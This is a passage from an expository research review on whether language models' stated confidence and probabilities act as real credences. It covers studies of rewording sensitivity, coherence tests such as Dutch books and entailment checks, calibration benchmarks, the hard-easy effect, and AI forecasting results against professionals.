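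Stated confidence shows the same weakness when the request is reworded. Xia and colleagues asked models for their confidence in the same answer in seven ways, using different scales, different words such as "certainty" and "probability", and verbal phrases such as "almost certain". GPT-4o's confidence in one answer, about a children's television series, ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, which is too wide to be a noisy report of one belief. Of five measures tested on nine models, stated confidence was the most sensitive to rewording. Converting phrases to numbers may account for some of the spread, and the GPT-4o example is extreme. A large Mistral model's figures for another answer ranged only from 0.80 to 1.00.

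The figures newer models give also depend on the format requested. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on everyday situations such as inferring rain from wet ground. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of figures at the ends of the scale in every set-up, by 7 to 39 percentage points. The format gave the models no new evidence, so the figures shouldn't have changed if they purely reported a credence.

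In the same experiments, the figures also responded to evidence. When a new sentence made a conclusion more or less likely, the average figure moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points in all 15 set-ups. In 13 of them, it moved less when the sentence began "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented the same information as something learned. Giving less weight to hearsay is sensible, so not every effect of wording counts against the belief view.

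Agreement across samples isn't a reliable standard either. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Adding misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, reduced accuracy to 33.8%. It is reasonable to give some weight to what others say, but the drop shows that a model can give the same answer in every sample and still be easily led to change it. The model kept its correct answers more often when it also knew related facts.

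### Where the phrases come from

If models learn confidence phrases as style, the text they learn from should have little to do with the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tested this on models whose training data is public. For each answer, they found ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence. They estimated each text's influence by comparing how training on it would change the network with how training on the model's own reply would change it.

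In OLMo2-13B, the texts about the topic had more influence than the texts about confidence in 0.78 comparisons for every one that went the other way, which fits the sceptic's account. The smaller OLMo2-7B doesn't fit that account, because its ratio was 1.42, meaning the texts about the topic usually had more influence.

When the researchers left the stated figure out of the method's calculation, the ratios hardly changed (0.75 and 1.41). They see this as a sign of robustness, but it suggests that the method reveals little about why the model wrote one figure rather than another.

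### Teaching a small model to report its record

If a network contains information that its stated figure leaves out, training might bring that information into the figure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B, with the plan and stopping conditions published in advance. Before training, the model gave nearly the maximum confidence almost every time, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on trivia, compared with 0.805 for a linear probe.

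Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state a figure based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. This trained the model to report its accuracy, although Cacioli describes it as teaching the model its own self-consistency, or how much its sampled answers agree. If all ten samples gave the same wrong answer, they would agree completely, but the target would be 5%.

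The registered plan failed. To avoid training on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions where the most common answer was right, and almost all of those had a target of 95%. With so few low targets to learn from, the model's AUROC fell to 0.509. Cacioli then departed from the plan and trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement didn't come just from learning a new format.

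The trained model wrote either 5% or 95% almost every time. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so its figures separated right answers from wrong ones well but were badly calibrated. Cacioli found no reliable improvement among questions of similar difficulty, which suggests that the model learned which questions it tends to get wrong rather than how to judge a particular answer. Its accuracy also fell from 57% to 50%. The follow-up is a single unplanned result on one small model. It suggests that training can connect the stated figure to internal information, but not that the two were connected before training.

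### An experiment that would separate the views

The swap experiment doesn't fit the simplest sceptical account, in which the figure only suits the surrounding text. It is consistent with a stronger version, in which the network may compute how familiar an answer looks, or whether it is the answer the model gave, and the wording of the request may then determine how that signal becomes a figure. Someone who thinks models have credences would say that the signal is a credence and that the figure is a poor report of it. Both accounts predict that changing the signal changes the figure, so they differ only about what else would change.

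Researchers could therefore apply Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use by repeating the swap and having the model make decisions as well as state a figure. Suppose the swap lowers the stated confidence in an answer from 90% to 40%. In separate runs, the model could choose whether to submit the answer, earning 1 point if it is right, or pass for 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, submitting has the higher expected score only when the model's credence is above 75%, so a model whose credence had fallen to 40% should now pass. If a wrong answer loses half a point, the threshold is 33%, so the model should still submit. If the swap left the model's choices unchanged, that would favor the sceptic.

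Some evidence already suggests that the signal has a wider role. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues disrupted the information about an answer and found that restoring the stored signal brought back the model's ability to detect errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues more generally for such a role. Calling an answer wrong may just be another way of stating low confidence, however, so the test needs choices with different penalties.

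The experiment also needs a check for whether the signal reflects familiarity. Researchers could choose a common and a rare name for the same correct answer, confirm that the model treats them as equivalent, and take the signal from each. If the signal represents how likely the answer is to be true, transferring either one should have the same effect. If the signal from the common name made the model more likely to submit an answer than the signal from the rare name did, the signal would be affecting decisions without being a credence in the answer.

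## Whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another

We can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another without knowing which answers were right, which we would need to know to measure calibration. This is possible because the laws of probability relate them in the same way whatever the facts turn out to be. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to Trump being elected president and 0.7 to someone else being elected. These add up to 1.2, so we can tell before the election that no evidence could justify both.

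The method therefore works for forecasts that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions about events up to 2028. On questions with earlier dates, they counted a check as failed if the mismatch was at least as bad as giving two opposite outcomes probabilities that add up to 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks that paired a claim with its negation and 56% of those that reworded a question.

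### Four tests on one model

Matta and colleagues tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and sampled 16 replies to each question at a temperature of 0.5. They applied these tests to its stated confidence, P(True) and sampled agreement:

- **Rival answers:** the probabilities of all the different answers to a question should add up to 1. The questions came from SimpleQA.
- **Product rule:** a question such as "Who is the spouse of this film's director?" has two steps. Confidence in the answer should equal the probability of the true director times the confidence in the spouse once the model is told who directed the film. These questions came from MuSiQue, a set that requires combining facts from Wikipedia.
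- **Entailment:** the model should not be surer of the full question than of its second step. This test also used MuSiQue.
- **Rewording:** two phrasings of a question should get the same confidence. The pairs came from ParaRel, a set of reworded factual questions.

| Test | Stated confidence | P(True) | Sampled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival answers: average distance of the total from 1 | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 |
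| Product rule: average gap | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Entailment: share of questions violating it | 4.9% | – | 31.0% |
| Rewording: average change | 0.025 | – | 0.163 |

Stated confidence looks best on the last three tests only because it was nearly always close to 1. A model that writes 1.0 every time satisfies the product rule, since 1.0 = 1.0 × 1.0, and never gives a question more confidence than its second step. But it can fail the test of rival answers. If the 16 replies contain six different answers and the model gives each 1.0 when asked about it separately, the total is 6. Sampled agreement passes that test automatically, because the shares of one set of replies always add up to 1.

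A total below 1 can be coherent, because the right answer may be one the model never sampled. Llama-3.2-3B's total was off by exactly 1, yet it had no calibration error, evidently because it gave every answer a probability of 0 and every answer was wrong.

### How much of the 31% is incoherence

Matta and colleagues' main result is that sampled agreement was higher for the full question than for its second step on 31% of the two-step questions. They call the second step logically easier because anyone who can answer the full question must also be able to answer that step. This is true of someone who knows the right answer and how to reach it, but it needn't be true of a model with a mistaken belief about the first step.

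Suppose Jones directed a film, but a model assigns 90% probability to Smith as the director and 10% to Jones. It assigns 100% to its answer for who Smith's spouse is, but only 10% to its answer for Jones's. If asked for the spouse of the film's director, the model should name Smith's spouse with a confidence of 0.9. If told that Jones directed the film and asked for Jones's spouse, it should answer with a confidence of 0.1. These probabilities are coherent, but the test records a large violation. The model also fails the product test, because 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01, not 0.9. That calculation leaves out the possibility that Smith directed the film, which accounts for nearly all of the model's confidence.

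A correct test has to allow for doubt about the first step. If t is the model's probability for the true director and s is its confidence in the second step, its confidence in the full question can be at most

t × s + (1 − t)

In the example this limit is 0.91, so a confidence of 0.9 is allowed. With t at 0.9 and s at 0.5, the limit is 0.55, so a confidence of 0.7 in the full question would be a real violation. If the model were certain of the true director, the limit would equal s, which is the limit Matta and colleagues used. They already estimated t for their product test, so they could compute this limit on the same data. It is never lower than s, so using it in place of s could lower the 31% but not raise it.

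Cases like Smith and Jones could in principle explain all of the violations. The paper doesn't report how often the model got the first step wrong, so its results don't show what share they do explain. Such cases may well be common, because a model that guesses the wrong director will probably name someone famous, whose spouse it is more likely to know. The same thing can happen when the model doesn't favor any one wrong director. A model undecided between five Americans could be 95% sure that the director was born in the United States, then become less sure when given the name of the actual director, whom it knows nothing about. An appendix describes the easier question as the first step instead of the second. A coherent model could fail that version too, because it might be 95% sure of the country and only 20% sure of the director.

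The sampling temperature could also produce violations. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the full question has one answer with a share of 0.5 and ten with 0.05 each, while the second step has two answers with shares of 0.6 and 0.4. The full question has the lower top share, as the test requires. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top shares to 0.91 and 0.69, so the full question now has the higher one, which violates the test. The effect on a model that reasons before answering is harder to predict, because the temperature affects every step of the reasoning.

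Chance also affects the results when there are only 16 replies. If a model's true share were 0.7 for both questions, the full question would get the higher measured share about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations are not noise, because sensitivity to rewording rose by 16% when they increased the number of replies from 4 to 16, but that evidence doesn't concern entailment. Their entailment results for five other models range from 14% to 40%, but the standard errors imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model.

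They acknowledge that sampled agreement may not match a model's credences, but argue that figures that violate the laws of probability are unfit for use whatever the cause. That is a fair reply about the effects of sampling, but it doesn't apply to the case of the wrong director, where the figures are consistent with those laws.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on events whose logical relations are clear. They showed the models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. Four basic ranges and their combinations gave 14 events, and they asked about each one in a separate session.

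In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.0334 too low. Suppose each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the return falls in that range. Someone could buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts would cancel, leaving a profit of about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

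For each set of probabilities, a program finds the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. This profit also measures how far the set is from coherent. In the example, raising the first two figures by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 would make the set coherent, and no smaller changes would work.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that this link depends on which consistency rule is tested. Across their forecasters, violations of the product rule for conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score on two sets of questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better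 models may do better on both measures, so a high correlation doesn't mean that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a news headline about the company or an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made its forecasts less coherent. Some of the irrelevant remarks increased the profit about tenfold. But when they asked about all 14 events in one request, the incoherence almost disappeared. Random sampling wasn't the main cause of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. The model seems able to make its forecasts agree when it gets the questions together, but doesn't work out the related probabilities when it gets only one.

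The method also worked for single days two, five and ten years ahead, where the profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar. A low profit doesn't show that the forecasts are good, because absurd forecasts can also be coherent.

### A model built to give probabilities

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, one sentence may follow from another, contradict it or do neither. For each label X, they asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked which label applies. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, and measured its confidence both from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "yes" and "no" and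 from the figures it stated.

| 480 pairs of "X" and "not X" | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with both statements above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both statements below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent, but its errors were about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests would produce. They were largest where it was unsure. When its probability for X was between 0.3 and 0.7, the total differed from 1 by 0.142 on average, compared with 0.018 when that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

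When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. This reveals a calibration error even without an answer key. Exactly one of the three statements about each item is true, so a third of all the statements are true. Jev's probabilities across all the statements averaged 0.380, which is about 0.047 too high. We can't tell from this average which probabilities were too high.

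### People are incoherent too

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged the chances of Biden and Trump winning various states in 2020. The sum of people's probabilities for the two candidates in the same state differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points. When people judged two results together, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, they rated the combination as more likely than at least one of the individual results 58.5% of the time. GPT-5 did this in 18.8% of cases, and its probabilities for the two candidates added up to almost exactly 100%.

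GPT-5 had an advantage on those totals because the prompt included its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so the prompt already contained its figure for one candidate when it gave a figure for the other. Its results may therefore be closer to those of GPT-OSS-120B answering all its questions together than to those of a model answering each question alone.

These people surely had beliefs about the election, so a model whose probabilities are incoherent may still have credences. But its figures can't all be read as exact credences from one coherent set. On the same pairs of statements, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities were too low in total and its stated figures too high, so at least one of the two must be an inaccurate measure of any credences it has. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of reading the probability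 rather than from the model's judgment.

Training on text may also produce some of this disagreement. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines two equally common groups of writers who disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. A perfect predictor of their text might give the claim 0.7 after a question in one style and 0.3 after a question in the other. If these were prices for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, someone could buy at 0.3, sell at 0.7 and keep 0.4 whether or not it is true. Style helps predict text because it is evidence about who is writing, but a user's choice of wording is no evidence about the answer.

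Dragonevskiy's tests of small models fit this account, though they don't prove it. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent by his main measure, which used one question format at a time. Bets on differences between its probabilities in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format still made an average of 6.4 cents per dollar. Bets on negated and reworded claims made almost nothing for questions about capital cities, but a median of 43 cents for questions about which of two mountains is higher. The model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 on most items, so some of its apparent coherence came from extreme confidence.

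Training can also make models more coherent. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson trained small models on an artificial language for ordering 200 objects. The models' probabilities were inconsistent at first but became more coherent after further training on text the models had generated. Betz and Richardson argue that suitably trained models can count as having degrees of belief. Coherence alone is weak evidence for this, because a program that gives each of three labels a probability of 1/3 and each negation 2/3 would pass all of Li and colleagues' tests without reading the items.

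### The cost of combining figures

Incoherence need not harm a user who acts on one figure at a time, always asks in the same way and has a good record for that kind of question. It becomes a problem when the user combines figures. Suppose a doctor asks separately about three diagnoses, exactly one of which is right, and gets 0.44, 0.40 and 0.30. These add up to 1.14, the same as Jev's average. If the doctor treats any condition with a probability of at least 0.4, two qualify, but none does once each figure is divided by 1.14 to make the total 1.

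Dividing each probability by the total makes the set coherent but not necessarily correct. Jev's probabilities from separate yes-or-no questions differed by 0.091 on average from those it gave for the multiple-choice question, and by 0.096 after this adjustment. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different forms of a question in one decision. When the options are exclusive, the multiple-choice form at least guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1.

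A user can also replace an incoherent set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set. This lowers the total squared error whatever the truth is, as in the accuracy argument for coherence, but it can make individual probabilities less accurate. If A is true, for example, changing the probabilities of A and not-A from 0.6 each to 0.5 each makes the probability of A less accurate. This may be why Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy when they adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions.

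Asking all the related questions in one request is simpler but doesn't help every model. It nearly eliminated the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts but left Jev's probabilities for statements and their negations as far from adding up to 1 as before.

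## How closely current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A model's probabilities can be coherent and still differ greatly from how often its answers are right, so measuring calibration requires comparing those probabilities with an answer key. Few such comparisons exist for the newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers now rarely publish any, and outside researchers' results usually appear after newer models have come out. The most useful recent test of stated confidence covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

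### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 multiple-choice questions that one of them had written by hand and kept private, so that models couldn't have trained on them. There were 50 in each of four categories:

- **Spatial reasoning:** for example, where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- **Precise arithmetic:** calculations in several steps, where one slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
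- **Word lookup:** for example, the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- **"Unknowable" questions:** for example, the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day.

Each of 15 models answered every question three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table shows ten of the models and a human volunteer. The last column gives the Brier score each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its probability for every answer.

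| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
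| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The paper ranks models by Brier score and calls Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. But the Brier score also rewards discrimination and accuracy, which is why Opus 4.5 beats Sonnet 4.5 despite a worse ECE. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at 0.103 for different reasons. Gemini was right more often, so it would have scored fairly well even if it had stated the same confidence for every answer. Varying its confidence improved Opus 4.6's score by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini, so Opus 4.6's confidence was a better guide to which answers to trust.

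Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. This does not necessarily mean they were poorly calibrated, since a perfectly calibrated model that always said 50% would score 0.25. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with the score for stating the same confidence every time. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better than that, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about the same, and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse.

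Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Its stated confidence was either about 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy was hardly higher when its confidence was higher. It was also one of the newest models in the test, so calibration doesn't automatically improve with each release. Within a generation, the larger model always had the better Brier score, but it was usually more accurate too.

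The volunteer had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The score of 0.105 is impressive, but one person is a poor stand-in for people in general. The figures are also inconsistent, since the accuracies for the four categories average 66%, not 70.5%. The claim that two models beat the human rests on a difference of 0.002, and a different set of 200 questions would probably move any of these scores by 0.01 or more.

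The scoring counts a refusal as a calibrated guess, even when a model refuses for legal reasons rather than because it is unsure of the answer. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time, mostly on word lookup, where OpenAI's models often declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

### Underconfidence on "unknowable" questions

On the "unknowable" questions, the better models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, so the questions weren't entirely unknowable. When a person invents three wrong colours for a kiosk, the true one may look the most natural, and a model could use that to guess. The volunteer got 28% right, so evidently didn't do this.

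The prompt may have caused some of this underconfidence. It defined 25 as "guessing randomly among the 4 options", so the models may have given that figure for any question they classed as a guess, without estimating their chance of answering it correctly.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues think underconfidence is the better error in most uses, and here it is nearly harmless. Someone who acts only on answers above 80% will ignore a guess whether the model marks it 25% or 45%. Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, though, and on questions that a model can answer, underconfidence costs its users unnecessary checking.

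### Overconfidence on hard tests, underconfidence on easy ones

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for it in 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, and registered their plan in advance. They report average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. (Averaging their tables question by question gives 81% and 72%, a gap of the same size.)

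The gap varied greatly between tests. These are averages over the 11 models on four of the six sets:

| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Overconfidence if every figure were 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 | −9 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT) | 94% | 82% | −12 | −7 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | +10 | +5 |
| Logic problems (LSAT) | 59% | 84% | +25 | +28 |

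The last column shows how little is needed to produce the effect. A program that wrote 87% after every answer would be underconfident on the first two tests and overconfident on the others, by amounts not far from the real ones. More generally, suppose average confidence rises by b points whenever accuracy rises by one point. Then

overconfidence on a test = average overconfidence − (1 − b) × (accuracy on that test − average accuracy)

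Any b below 1 gives a hard-easy effect, even if the model isn't overconfident on average. Over these four tests b was only about 0.07, so the effect comes almost entirely from stated confidence that barely changed from test to test.

A hard-easy effect doesn't always reveal a bias. A model that is calibrated across two tests combined will still show the effect if its stated confidence didn't reflect which test was harder. Luck can also produce the effect if someone judges difficulty by the results, because an unlucky run of wrong answers makes a short test look harder than it was.

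Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, that rules out both explanations. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for each guess, so luck plays no part, and the question states the margin that makes it easy or hard. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Between these two margins, b was about 0.56. The models' confidence rose with the margin, but only a little over half as much as it should have, and this is a real error.

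Models differed widely in how much their overconfidence rose with difficulty. For each added point of difficulty, Claude Haiku 3's rose by almost exactly one point, so its stated confidence barely changed with the margin, while DeepSeek-R1's rose by only 0.05. Some of R1's success may come from memory, since an automated judge found strong signs of specific life-table values in 71.5% of its replies. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed such signs in only one of 751 replies and still had an ECE of 0.04.

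Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found the same effect in three models from 2024. The models' confidence responded to difficulty even less than people's does. Llama-3-70B got 90% of high-school biology questions right and 31% of expert chemistry questions. Its ECE on the chemistry questions was 0.51, which implies average confidence of about 81%, so its confidence was only about 10 points lower than on the biology questions, although its accuracy was nearly 60 points lower.

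Their remedy was to show a model ten questions and ask how many it could answer, without having it answer them. Averaged over nine subjects, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13. The paper reports a larger reduction, 58%, because its table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. The method seems to work largely by making models more cautious. On college biology, where Llama had been almost perfectly calibrated, its ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17. Users also can't use one estimate for ten questions to decide which answers to check.

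### Whether more reasoning helps

Two of these tests suggest that reasoning improves stated confidence. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%, and the differences in ECE were no larger than the variation between runs. The gain from low to standard effort therefore seems to be mostly in discrimination, with no further gain at high effort.

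The contrast on LifeEval was sharper. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the five models that Michael and colleagues class as reasoning models and 0.48 for the six they class as chat models. However, the comparison is between different models, not one model at different settings, and the classes don't separate the models cleanly. On the LSAT problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classed as a chat model, got 97% right, like the best reasoning models. The two Claude models classed as reasoning models got 42% and 45% right, with stated confidence of 81% and 71%.

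This is consistent with the finding that reasoning makes the agreement among a base model's sampled answers underconfident, because agreement and stated confidence are different quantities. Agreement depends only on the final answers from many lines of reasoning, not on how careful each line was. Stated confidence comes at the end of a single line of reasoning, so it can depend on what happened in that line. For example, it might be 95% after a check of the result, or 40% after a contradiction.

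Michael and colleagues point out that once a model's written reasoning contains "the answer should be C", the model will give the letter C a very high probability, whatever the quality of the reasoning. For this reason, they moved a planned comparison of token probability with stated confidence to an appendix.

However, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models of the time on questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on real events, and found that extended reasoning made calibration worse. The type of question may explain the conflicting results. A model can test its answer by checking arithmetic or working through a life table, but it can't settle by reasoning whether a bill will pass next month. A long argument for one outcome could leave it more confident than the evidence justifies. This is a guess, since nobody has varied the reasoning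 effort of one current model across both kinds of question.

### Forecasts of real events

Questions about the future have a big advantage as tests because the answer can't have been in a model's training data if the event happens after training. The model also can't look the answer up, so a good forecaster must often give middling probabilities.

In the Kalshi results, all five models were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.12 to 0.40, and models with similar accuracy differed by a factor of three in calibration error. Only one had a positive Brier skill score. The other four did no better than someone who gave every question the overall frequency. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) likewise found that four newer models made similar predictions and couldn't beat a bookmaker, but differed sharply in calibration. However, 104 matches is a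 small sample for measuring calibration. If a model gives about 60% to 30 of its picks, chance alone can easily move their success rate by 9 points.

Full forecasting systems do much better. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these averages for the bots:

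| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a shortfall of about 0.3%, which is well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

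These scores combine calibration with discrimination, but they still limit how overconfident the bots can be. A team that gives 95% to events that happen 70% of the time loses about 32 points per question compared with a team that says 70%. Bots that regularly made this mistake couldn't match the professionals' scores unless they were far better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or the professionals were also badly calibrated.

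The bots usually submit a processed forecast rather than a model's own stated confidence. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap it at a minimum and a maximum. The cap matters because logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. The tournament is therefore good evidence that developers can build calibrated forecasters out of current models, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot will give a calibrated probability when asked for one.

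The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Cassi's system ranked above them on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical extrapolation.

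Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. Its remark that professionals lead Metaculus' contests "by a large margin" also doesn't fit the 2026 results. Its better objection is that an AI system anchored to prediction markets will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the news doesn't justify a change. Such a system's calibration could also come from the market. That would do no harm where a market exists, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no market.

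In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If he is right, the 2025 Kalshi results are a poor guide to the models people use now. He adds that researchers still need to find out how far this success carries over to less conventional questions.

### Limits of the answer keys

All these results assume that the answer key is right. For yes-or-no questions, suppose the key is wrong on a fraction e of them, regardless of how the model answers. Answers that are really right with probability p will then match the key with probability

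p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + e(1 − 2p)

At a stated probability of 0.5, errors in the answer key cancel out. At 0.99, if 3% of the key is wrong, only about 96% of the answers match it, so a calibrated model looks three points overconfident. Errors in the key therefore distort the results most at the high probabilities that people are most likely to act on. A hospital that wants to accept answers at 0.99 without review can't test that threshold against a key that is wrong 3% of the time. Keeping questions private protects them from leaking into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the key, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge.

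Which replies are counted also matters. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model gave a readable answer to, which cut the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because their plan had no rule for scoring them. The models were most openly unsure in those replies, so leaving them out may make the models look somewhat more confident than they were.

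Multiple-choice tests leave out much of ordinary use. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a blind guess at an open question is almost always wrong. A model that has learned to write 25% when it is guessing could therefore be badly overconfident on open questions. Most of these tests are also in English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and found an ECE of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. The gap remained on questions where both prompts led to the same answer, so the extra error came from the stated confidence rather than the choice of option. The gap was small on a second set of questions, about whether one sentence follows from another.

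For long answers, it isn't clear what the answer key should contain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that when many different replies are acceptable, both the confidence and the correctness of a reply become hard to define. For example, a page of medical advice might contain nine sound recommendations and one dangerous one. Marking the whole page right or wrong hides this mix, and a stated confidence of 90% could mean that nine tenths of the advice is sound or that all of it is probably sound.

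Some questions never get an answer. Alexander's example is how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody will see what the market would have done if the other had won. A forecaster could give a probability of a crash under each winner, but the outcome would test at most one of them. No single event can test the difference between the two probabilities, which is the effect in question. Researchers could check that difference on average by assigning the condition at random in many similar cases, as in a drug trial, but nobody assigns election winners that way.

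## How people read a model's stated confidence

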